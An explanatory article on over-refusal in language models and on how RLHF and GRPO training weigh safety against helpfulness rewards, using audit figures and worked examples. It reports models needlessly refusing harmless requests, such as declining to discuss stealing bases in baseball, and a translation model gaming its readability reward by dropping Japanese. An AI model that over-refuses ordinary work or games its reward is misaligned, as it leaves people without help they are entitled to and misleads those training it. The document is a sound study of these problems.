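Lambert writes that refusals like the Python example have become less prominent as chatbots have spread, and that the industry has settled on a narrower set of harms. He gives no refusal rates. The audit offers a partial check because it covers three generations of Meta's small Llama models, released in 2023 and 2024.

| Over-refusal on | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
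|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| XSTest | 9.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| OR-Bench | 10.4% | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| ToxiGen | 6.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% |

BOLD's prompts are mostly harmless and come from Wikipedia. Over-refusal fell between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on every test except ToxiGen. Al Hasan and Biswas compared generations on ToxiGen and concluded that refusal behaviour is stable within a model family, but the other three tests suggest a real improvement. Correcting the *XSTest* rates would multiply them all by 1.8, which would not change the direction. The Qwen models show no similar trend. Their OR-Bench rate was already below 1% in Qwen-1.5, rose to 2.9% in Qwen-2 and fell back to 0.8% in Qwen-2.5.

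This supports Lambert's claim for one family of open models. It doesn't settle the question for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, which the audit doesn't cover, or for any model released in 2026. Lambert notes that many chat services run separate safety filters on prompts and replies. Users may get refusals from these filters that a test of the model alone would miss.

### Where the rates can mislead

An over-refusal rate depends on a judgment about which prompts are harmless. If 3% of the "harmless" prompts in a test were actually harmful, a model that refused exactly the right prompts would still score 3%, and any model that scored lower would have answered some harmful requests. Eleven of the audit's 22 models scored below 3% on OR-Bench, which used language models to check whether prompts were harmless, so small differences among those 11 may mean very little.

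Some labels reflect a developer's rules more than any agreed idea of harm. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a user describes a stranger with a racial slur and asks how to stay safe. The approved reply is "Sorry, I cannot help you with that." Many people would prefer an answer that objected to the slur and still gave safety advice. In another example, a user asks what happened in Beijing in the 1980s. The approved answer covers economic reform and city life but omits a politically sensitive event of 1989, while the answer marked unsafe includes it. A model could follow these labels perfectly and still seem evasive to many users.

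Judge models agree more closely on over-refusal than on harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models and found that the over-refusal rates they measured had a correlation of 0.990 across models and tests, while the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Most disagreements involved partial help or answers with disclaimers.

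One of the researchers also read 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These counts total 88, but they could total at most 50 if the judges gave different labels each time. The comparison may have used broader categories than the original labels, but as published it is weak evidence of either judge's accuracy.

Keyword filters can miss refusals that use unusual wording and flag useful answers that begin with an apology. They also miss bland answers such as the evasive reply to the football question, which a filter would probably count as compliance because it contains no standard refusal phrase. A judge model might recognise that evasion, but it could still pass a vague answer that stays on the subject.

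A model's answers can get worse even as it refuses less often, so refusal rates alone can be misleading. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tested an existing method called Surgical, which reduces refusals by altering the model's internal activity as it writes. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut refusals on *XSTest* from 34% to 7%. But when GPT-4o-mini compared answers to ordinary instructions, it chose the altered model's answers only 35.7% of the time, where 50% would have meant equal quality.

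### Scores that combine safety and over-refusal

Researchers often want a single number for ranking methods. Zhang and colleagues use

$$T = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)o,$$

where $a$ is the percentage of jailbreaks that succeed, $o$ is the over-refusal rate, and a lower $T$ is better. The weight $\lambda$ here has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. It sets how much safety counts, and someone has to choose it by hand, just as a developer chooses the coefficients in a training reward.

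Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for their main results. They suggest 0.3 to 0.5 for coding assistants and creative tools, and 0.7 to 0.9 for uses such as healthcare and children's applications. The table applies three of these weights to their results for Llama-3-8B. RB is a defence that changes how the model represents harmful text internally.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | $a$ | $o$ | $T$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | $T$ at $\lambda=0.7$ | $T$ at $\lambda=0.9$ |
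|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7 | 40.3 | 27.0 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 5.2 | 55.9 | 30.5 | 20.4 | 10.3 |
| RB | 5.5 | 76.0 | 40.7 | 26.6 | 12.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.6 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 10.3 |

When safety and helpfulness are weighted equally, Zhang and colleagues' method scores highest by a wide margin, and the original model beats both DPO and RB. DPO overtakes the original model when the safety weight reaches about 0.65, and RB does so at about 0.81, even though RB refuses three-quarters of the borderline prompts. At 0.9, DPO ties with Zhang and colleagues' method.

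The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a failure rate against deliberate attacks and the other is a failure rate on prompts chosen to be confusing. Neither measures how often such prompts come up in ordinary use. A children's app and a coding assistant would receive different mixtures of the two, so a model with the same value of $T$ could be good for one and poor for the other.

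## How is a helpfulness term added to a safety reward?

Three companies have published different ways to keep a safety reward from dominating training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) changed the mix of prompts that the policy trained on. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), a report on its open chat models, used two reward models and a rule for switching between them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI graded many small behaviours separately and added the results to a helpfulness score. Developers no longer use these methods as published, but they still use parts of each.

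### Changing the mix of prompts

The larger share of helpfulness prompts that Bai and colleagues used left the reward formula alone, yet the share of prompts acts as a hidden coefficient. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the training prompts are harmful and earn a safety score $s$, while the rest are harmless and earn a helpfulness score $h$. The average reward is

$$J = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[s].$$

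Dividing by $1-p$ gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of $p/(1-p)$, without changing which policy is best. The safety weight is 1 if half the prompts are harmful and 0.25 if a fifth are.

When each prompt is scored for either safety or helpfulness, but not both, the share of each kind of prompt matters even more under GRPO. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying every safety score by ten would leave the advantages unchanged. Changing the mix of prompts is the main way left to change the balance between safety and helpfulness.

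The share $p$ of harmful prompts in the mix affects the best policy only when the policy can't tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it can tell them all apart, it can refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest at any value of $p$. Suppose a refusal earns 1 on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one, while an answer earns 0 on a harmful prompt and 0.9 on a harmless one. For prompts the policy can't tell apart, refusing them all earns $p + 0.1(1-p)$ on average and answering them all earns $0.9(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ refusing earns more (0.55 against 0.45), and at $p = 0.4$ answering does (0.54 against 0.46). So a modest change in the mix can switch the policy from refusing all of these prompts, including the harmless ones, to answering all of them, including the harmful ones, without making it any better at telling them apart.

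Mu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for an answer. As the ratio changed, the model's safety and over-refusal rose or fell together.

The balance of examples in the reward model's training data also matters. Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human safety ratings, and it refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons. But only a third of the harmless prompts in that data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model ended up scoring needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. They then added a refusal to the bad answers for every harmless prompt, and the retrained model no longer refused everything.

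Larger reward models seem to lose less accuracy on helpfulness when harmlessness data is weighted more heavily. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes and raised the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

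Adding harmless prompts can also fail to prevent needless refusals if their wording is too unlike that of the harmful prompts. A policy that learns to answer questions about hurricanes may still refuse a question about killing a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that, in one supervised training setup, a general set of harmless instructions sharply increased refusals of benign prompts, while harmless prompts built from the wording of the harmful ones kept refusals much lower.

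Developers still rely on mixing harmful and harmless prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Safety made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning mixture, with five harmful prompts for every harmless one. This training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The high ratio of harmful prompts would encourage refusals, although the way Reflection scored the answers may also have contributed. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

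### Switching between two reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness, $R_h$, and another for safety, $R_s$, each giving scores from 0 to 1. It also tagged the training prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. During reinforcement learning with PPO, an answer earned

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged, or if } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

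Meta then stretched and rescaled these scores to balance them against the KL penalty, which didn't change their order.

On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of at least 0.15 gets its full helpfulness score as the reward, and a higher safety score adds nothing. On a tagged prompt, the policy gets the safety-only reward that leads to refusals and bland answers.

*Llama 2* reports safety and helpfulness scores for several answers to a user who wants "hilariously spicy roasts" for a comedy event. The answers come from models trained on different amounts of safety data. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying Meta's rule to these scores.

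| Answer | $R_s$ | $R_h$ | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about stupidity and weight | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A joke about wrinkles, with a reminder to be kind | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | **0.66** |
| A refusal followed by two mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| A refusal with general advice about humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | **0.94** | 0.41 |

Whether the prompt is tagged determines whether training pushes the model towards joking or towards refusing with a lecture. If the prompt is untagged, the wrinkle joke gets the highest reward. If it is tagged, the refusal with no jokes does, scoring slightly above the refusal that offers two.

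The reward also changes abruptly at the threshold. If the wrinkle joke had scored 0.14 for safety instead of 0.18, its reward on an untagged prompt would have dropped from 0.66 to 0.14. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. One answer in the report, which explains how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so its reward on an untagged prompt would be 0.98. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, criticised the method for this kind of case, where the two reward models strongly disagree.

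Meta also measured how adding safety data affected false refusals, its term for over-refusals. It trained six versions of the model, each with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. The average helpfulness score stayed level. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe (a sweet), they rose from 15% to 27%.

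This experiment varied the data but not the switching rule, so it can't show whether the switch caused or prevented any refusals. It does show how much the refusal rate depends on the test. *Llama we doing this again*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the 0.05% rate "clearly very false", citing early public testing. Both could be right, because people who test a new chatbot's limits send it far more borderline prompts than Meta's helpfulness set contained.

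In 2025 DeepSeek used a simpler switch, applying either the safety or the helpfulness reward according to the prompt's dataset. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions no threshold like Meta's, so an unsafe answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset could keep its full score. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the final answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on preference scores could lead the policy to exploit them.

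### Separate terms for separate behaviours

A single safety score doesn't show whether a reply lost points for giving dangerous instructions or for lecturing the user. In OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, Mu and colleagues split the judgement into about twenty propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply. Examples are "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply", "is judgmental", "contains disallowed content" and "gives a complete and accurate response". A language model that stays fixed during training grades each statement, and its probability of answering yes serves as the score, between 0 and 1.

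Which statements are desirable depends on the prompt. OpenAI's researchers sorted prompts by the reply they wanted:

- A **hard refusal**, for requests such as criminal advice, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A **soft refusal**, for users who express a wish to harm themselves, acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help.
- **Compliance** is the right reply to everything else, including requests to classify or summarise text about harmful subjects.

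Rules then rank the possible replies. For a hard-refusal prompt, a short apology and refusal ranks above a judgmental refusal, which ranks above a reply with disallowed content. For a compliance prompt, a refusal ranks low. Unlike the refusal penalty in the Qwen3Guard experiment, this low ranking discourages unnecessary refusals without penalizing correct ones.

The total reward adds the graded statements to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

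$$R_{\text{total}} = R_h + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum also includes the probabilities of five overall classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised the average of

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\bigr)$$

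over all pairs in which reply $a$ should outrank reply $b$. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better reply leads by a full point.

Take a question about how to kill a person, with invented helpfulness scores and only two graded statements, "judgmental" and "disallowed content".

| Reply | $R_h$ | Desired rank | $R_{\text{total}}$ after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
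| Judgmental refusal | 0.8 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Full instructions | 2.0 | 3 | −1.5 |

The helpfulness scores rank the replies in the reverse of the correct order, and the average loss is 2.0. Weights of −1.3 on "judgmental" and −3.5 on "disallowed content" correct the order, with a one-point gap between consecutive replies, and reduce the loss to zero.

Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of reply seem to be enough. The researchers used only 518 human-labelled replies to tune the grader's instructions. They also tried setting the weights by hand, which generally led to more over-refusal. ENCORE, a method by Li, Chen and colleagues, instead gives less weight to safety rules whose ratings are more spread out, because such rules are worse at picking the answers that people prefer.

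### What the separate terms achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second added human safety ratings from the corrected data, and the third used the rule-based terms. Members of the research team judged replies without knowing which model wrote them, and automatic graders judged replies to two public sets of prompts. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

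| Training | Safe (human judges) | Not over-refusing (human judges) | Safe (WildChat) | Not over-refusing (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Rule-based terms | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

The model trained on human ratings declined to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the rule-based model answered. The rule-based model over-refused about 3% of the time, compared with about 15% for the model trained on human ratings. It also scored highest on a measure that weights safety and usefulness equally, with 97.1 against 95.8 for helpfulness-only training and 91.7 for human ratings.

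Equal weighting favors the rule-based model, though. The team tested both models on unsafe prompts filtered from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The rule-based model gave about four times as many unsafe replies as the model trained on human ratings according to two automatic checkers, and over twenty times as many according to the team's own grader. A developer who cared mainly about safety could reasonably choose the human ratings.

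The human judges' safety figures also look better than they would on harmful prompts alone, because most of the prompts in that test were harmless. The percentages and their error margins are consistent with a total of 330 replies, which would mean the rule-based model gave nine unsafe replies. If all nine were responses to the 70 or so prompts that called for refusal, the model would have failed on about 13% of those prompts.

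In other runs with smaller policies, the researchers dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and kept only the rule-based terms. Over-refusal rose slightly, so the rule against refusing seems to have done most to limit it on those prompts. Adding the same terms to over-cautious reward models also reduced over-refusal, by about 16 percentage points for the model trained on human ratings and about 10 points for one trained on outdated safety data.

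The method depends on a capable grader. The fitted reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 1.5% of comparisons on harmless prompts with the largest grader, and in 33% with the smallest. Over-refusal also rose as graders got smaller. Even the largest grader was least accurate when judging whether a reply was complete and accurate, at 83%, compared with 98% when judging whether it refused. The method should therefore catch refusals more reliably than bland answers.

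Another weakness of adding the terms is that a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any fixed penalty. In the invented example, instructions that scored 5 for helpfulness would total 1.5 after the 3.5 penalty, more than the short refusal scored.

OpenAI has said that it has used rule-based rewards in safety training since GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar style of reward, though with scores set by hand. On a harmful prompt, a safe reply earns 1.5. On a prompt that is merely sensitive, a safe reply earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0, so a safe reply that complies earns three times as much as a refusal.

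### What each design must know in advance

All three designs need someone, or some program, to sort the prompts before training starts.

| Design | What it must know about the prompt | What it measures in the answer | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix | Whether it belongs with the harmful or the harmless prompts | One score | The share of each kind of prompt |
| Switched reward | Whether it might draw out an unsafe answer | A safety score and a helpfulness score | The tags and the threshold |
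| Separate terms | Whether to comply, refuse firmly or refuse gently | A helpfulness score and about twenty graded statements | The rules, the ranking and the share of each kind of prompt |

Using the prompt mix requires the least from a developer, because prompts can be sorted by source, as Bai and colleagues could do with their two sets of comparisons. The reward model must then learn to tell the kinds of prompt apart, and Bai and colleagues think theirs may have roughly done so.

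Separate terms require the most sorting of prompts, which is hard to get right. Mu and colleagues used a program to label their training prompts and compared its labels with human ones. The two agreed on 96% of the prompts the program marked for soft refusal and 90% of those it marked for hard refusal, but only 85% of those it marked for compliance. When the program wrongly marks a prompt for compliance, the reward penalises the model for a refusal that people wanted.

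Some requests don't fit any label well. In response to the question about igniting a pyrogen, GPT-5 withheld the figures but offered other help. A compliance label would reward giving the figures, and a hard-refusal label would penalise the other help, because Mu and colleagues' rules for hard refusals penalise anything beyond a brief refusal. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, which can reward a partial answer like this one.

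## How sensitive is the result to the chosen weights?

When a developer subtracts a cost from a helpfulness score, a small change in the weight can switch the policy from always answering to always refusing. Suppose a policy has only two possible replies to a borderline prompt. It answers with probability $p$, for a helpfulness reward of 1 and a cost of +1, or it refuses, for a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Under $R = h - w \cdot c$, an answer scores $1-w$ and a refusal scores $w$, so the average reward is

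$$p(1-w) + (1-p)w = w + p(1-2w).$$

If $w$ is below 0.5, the reward increases with $p$, so the best policy always answers; if $w$ is above 0.5, the best policy always refuses. At exactly 0.5, the reward is the same for every value of $p$.

A KL penalty softens the switch. By the earlier formula for the odds of refusing, a policy that starts with probability $p_0$ of answering has these odds of answering at its best:

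$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \cdot e^{(1-2w)/\lambda}.$$

The table shows the resulting probability of answering when $p_0$ is 0.5.

| Weight $w$ | No KL penalty | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Both penalty strengths come from real training runs. Dai and colleagues used 0.1, and Kim and Kumar used 0.001, which hardly makes the switch more gradual with rewards of this size. The result also depends on how often the model answered before training. A model that initially answered 90% of the time would still answer 55% of the time at $w = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

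The strength of the KL penalty is therefore another weight to choose. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which uses a model's own confidence as its safety reward, compared several values. The weakest penalty, 0.0001, produced a model that resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 3.7 points on HumanEval, a coding test. A penalty of 0.005 gave the best general scores, and the model still resisted 98.3% of attacks.

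### Many prompts, many possible answers

Real training involves thousands of prompts, and each has its own threshold, as the questions about football and medication did. If these thresholds were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, moving $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 would make the model switch from answering to refusing on a quarter of the prompts, and the refusal rate would rise gradually as $w$ increased. If the scorers gave most borderline prompts similar scores, the thresholds would be close together and the refusal rate would jump suddenly.

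The hedged answer to the Python question scored highest at intermediate weights, but some compromises don't score highest at any weight. In the two-reply example, a partial answer with a cost of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.7 would score highest for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. With a helpfulness of only 0.4, it would never score highest, because the full answer scores more than 0.5 at any weight below 0.5 and the refusal scores more than 0.5 at any weight above it. No choice of $w$ would make the policy favor that partial answer, even if the developer preferred it to both the full answer and the refusal.

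### Seven weights in one experiment

Dai and colleagues ran the best-known test of fixed weights, as a baseline for their own method. They trained Alpaca-7B with the reward $h - w \cdot c$, once for each of seven values of $w$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's replies with those of the original Alpaca-7B, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two lowest weights, 0.01 and 0.5, improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, while the three highest, 5, 10 and 100, did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes but gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training. The sweep covered a 10,000-fold range, but any good fixed weight lay between 0.5 and 5. A developer who didn't know this would probably need several full training runs to find a good weight.

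These results are good evidence that the weight matters but weak evidence about which weight to use, because the range from 0.5 to 5 comes from one pair of scoring models and one small model from 2023. The win rates also don't measure how often each model refused.

Using GPT-4 as a judge is another limitation. Its instructions for rating harmlessness included the rule that an already safe reply "has to try to bring more helpful information". A bland refusal could therefore lose points for harmlessness, which blurs the two measures. In the main Safe RLHF experiment, GPT-4 and human judges agreed that training had improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, but differed on how much. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness from human judges and 245 from GPT-4.

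Other experiments suggest that a weight that suits one model may not suit another. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models for safety with ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. Over-refusal on *XSTest* stayed at 0.8% for Qwen3-4B but rose from 0.4% to 25.6% for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

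*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares a weight that moved between 3 and 10 during training with a fixed weight of 30. With the moving weight, nearly half of the unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts fell below the safety threshold. The fixed weight enforced safety much more strongly, but it also gave low rewards to many replies that were safe and potentially useful. Because the weights differed in both size and whether they could move, the separate effect of each difference is unknown.

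### What a weight of 1 means

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. If two reward models both follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a weight of 1 means that a 73% preference for one answer's helpfulness cancels out a 73% preference for the other answer's harmlessness. Small choices in training the reward models can upset this balance. Dai and colleagues also trained their cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels, which can push its scores further apart. In the second and third rounds of training, they added a penalty on large scores to both their reward and cost models, which pulls scores closer together. A weight of 2 might therefore strike a different balance in the third round than in the first.

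The spread of the scores matters as much as their scale. Reinforcement learning compares answers that the policy writes, so a reward influences training only to the extent that it differs between those answers. For a pass-or-fail safety score, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half of the answers fail and about 0.1 when one in a hundred does. As a model becomes safer, its safety scores therefore vary much less, and the same coefficient gives them less influence.

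Sometimes there is no variation at all. If each reply is safe with probability $q$, the chance that a group of $G$ replies contains both safe and unsafe ones is

$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G.$$

A group of eight replies has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe replies when $q$ is 0.5, but only about an 8% chance when $q$ is 0.99 or 0.01. If the replies are all safe or all unsafe, they get the same safety score, so raising the safety weight has no effect. Chen and colleagues, who derived this formula for GRPO, found that half of their groups of eight replies to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe.

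A small weight on helpfulness can also fail to reduce its influence when safety scores are equal. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that handle images and conversation, with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. When all the replies in a group are equally safe, only helpfulness varies, so GRPO's rescaling cancels the factor of 0.1. The weight matters only when safety varies too.

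### How GRPO changes the balance

The usual way to apply GRPO to several rewards is to add them up and normalise the total using the group's mean and standard deviation, which lets the reward with the larger spread dominate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) derives the correlation between the resulting advantage and each reward. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$, so the advantage has a correlation of $1/5.1 \approx 0.20$ with the first reward and $5/5.1 \approx 0.98$ with the second. Training will therefore mostly optimise the second reward, even though both have a weight of 1.

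Adding the rewards first can also hide how good an answer was. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method from NVIDIA, gives an example with two replies per prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose one reward is for safety and the other for helpfulness. On prompt A, one reply fails both tests and the other is safe but unhelpful, so their totals are 0 and 1. On prompt B, one reply fails both and the other passes both, so their totals are 0 and 2.

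| | Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages after normalising each reward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Prompt B | 0, 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO reinforces a safe but useless reply as strongly as one that is both safe and useful. GDPO normalises the rewards separately within the group before adding them, so it reinforces the useful reply twice as strongly. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch to keep update sizes steady as developers add more rewards.

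Dropping the division by the standard deviation would also give the two prompts different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, the model never learned the required output format.

Normalising each reward first also makes training less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose a group contains two safe refusals and one helpful but unsafe answer. Their safety rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and their helpfulness rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With a helpfulness weight of 1, the advantages depend on the safety weight as follows.

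| Safety weight | GRPO: each refusal | GRPO: unsafe answer | Normalised first: each refusal | Normalised first: unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.58 | +1.15 | −0.006 | +0.012 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | +0.58 | −1.15 | +0.006 | −0.012 |

With GRPO, a 2% change in the weight reverses the direction of the push but leaves it at full size. With GDPO's order of operations, the push grows in proportion to the difference between the weights. In the middle row, where the weights are equal, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out. This contradicts *GDPO*, which gives this pattern of rewards as a case where the method would produce non-zero advantages.

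### The shared denominator

With three or more terms, changing one weight affects the influence of all the others. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when GRPO normalises a weighted total, the effective weight on each term is

$$\tilde{w}_j = \frac{w_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that term within the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. Every term shares this denominator, and it depends on every weight.

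Suppose a reward combines a helpfulness score, a penalty for harm and a penalty for length, which are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. With all three weights at 1, the total reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Raising the harm weight to 3 increases this to $\sqrt{1 + 9 + 1} \approx 3.32$.

| Term | Weight before | Effective weight before | Weight after | Effective weight after |
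|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Harm | 1 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Length | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.30 |

The developer tripled one weight. Its effective value rose by only 57%, while the effective weight on helpfulness fell by almost half.

Within a single group, harm still counts exactly three times as much as helpfulness, but the balance shifts when training combines many groups, each with its own denominator. On an innocent prompt where all the sampled answers are equally safe and equally long, helpfulness has an effective weight of 1 whatever the harm weight is. On a borderline prompt like the one in the table, raising the harm weight lowers the effective weight of helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.30. A higher harm weight therefore weakens helpfulness most on the prompts where over-refusal is most likely.

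Girgis and colleagues also normalise each term before applying the weights. In the example, helpfulness would then keep a weight of 1 on both prompts. In their full method, the weights always add up to one, so raising one weight still lowers the others, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the spread of the scores.

### The repair has a cost

Normalising each reward separately makes a tiny difference in safety count as much as a large difference in helpfulness. This can go wrong, as the three invented replies to "How do I shoot a goal in football?" show. The refusal scored 0.99 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness, the bland answer 0.97 and 0.30, and the full answer 0.90 and 0.90.

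| Reply | Advantage if added first, equal weights | Advantage if normalised first, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −0.85 | −0.06 |
| Bland answer | −0.26 | **+0.09** |
| Full answer | **+1.10** | −0.02 |

Adding the scores before normalising them strongly favours the full answer, while normalising first slightly favours the bland one because it stretches the narrow range of safety scores to match the wide range of helpfulness scores. For this group, normalising first ranks the answers as a raw helpfulness weight of about 0.11 would. That weight is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and it falls in the narrow range where the bland answer wins. A developer who normalised first would have to set the helpfulness weight above 1.08 to favour the full answer.

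Normalising each reward still leaves weights to choose. Instead of staying fixed throughout training, the trade-off between safety and helpfulness now varies with how much the sampled answers in each group differ in reward.

### What the experiments found

In most of the published comparisons, normalising first worked better, but few of the tasks had anything to do with refusals.

Ichihara and colleagues trained translation models on two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readable Japanese. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to raise its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered a request for a translation with a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the researchers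 normalised each reward first. The failure resembles the collapse into refusals, but the task did not involve safety.

GDPO's tests covered tool use, maths and coding, with rewards for correctness, format, length and running without errors, but none concerned safety. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 29.4% correctly after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It also exceeded the length limit less often after GDPO.

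Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on the length reward for a larger model, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The table shows the average percentage of answers over the length limit, which was 54.2% before training. In the last two columns, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, only if correct | GDPO, only if correct |
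|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 13.8 |

Halving the weight on the original length reward barely changed the results. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the model learned to be brief at every weight. The weight had a clearer effect once the length reward depended on a correct answer. A safety reward that a policy can earn by refusing may behave like the original length reward, in which case lowering its weight a little would not reduce over-refusal.

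Girgis and colleagues tested safety only in the sense of avoiding physical danger. In a simple grid game, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. When they added the rewards before normalising, even a weight of 0.01 on lava made the agent avoid it almost completely. When they normalised before adding, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. GRPO's rescaling probably explains the difference. If every attempt in a group reached the goal, the attempts could differ only in their contact with lava, and GRPO would scale that difference up to full strength at any weight above zero.

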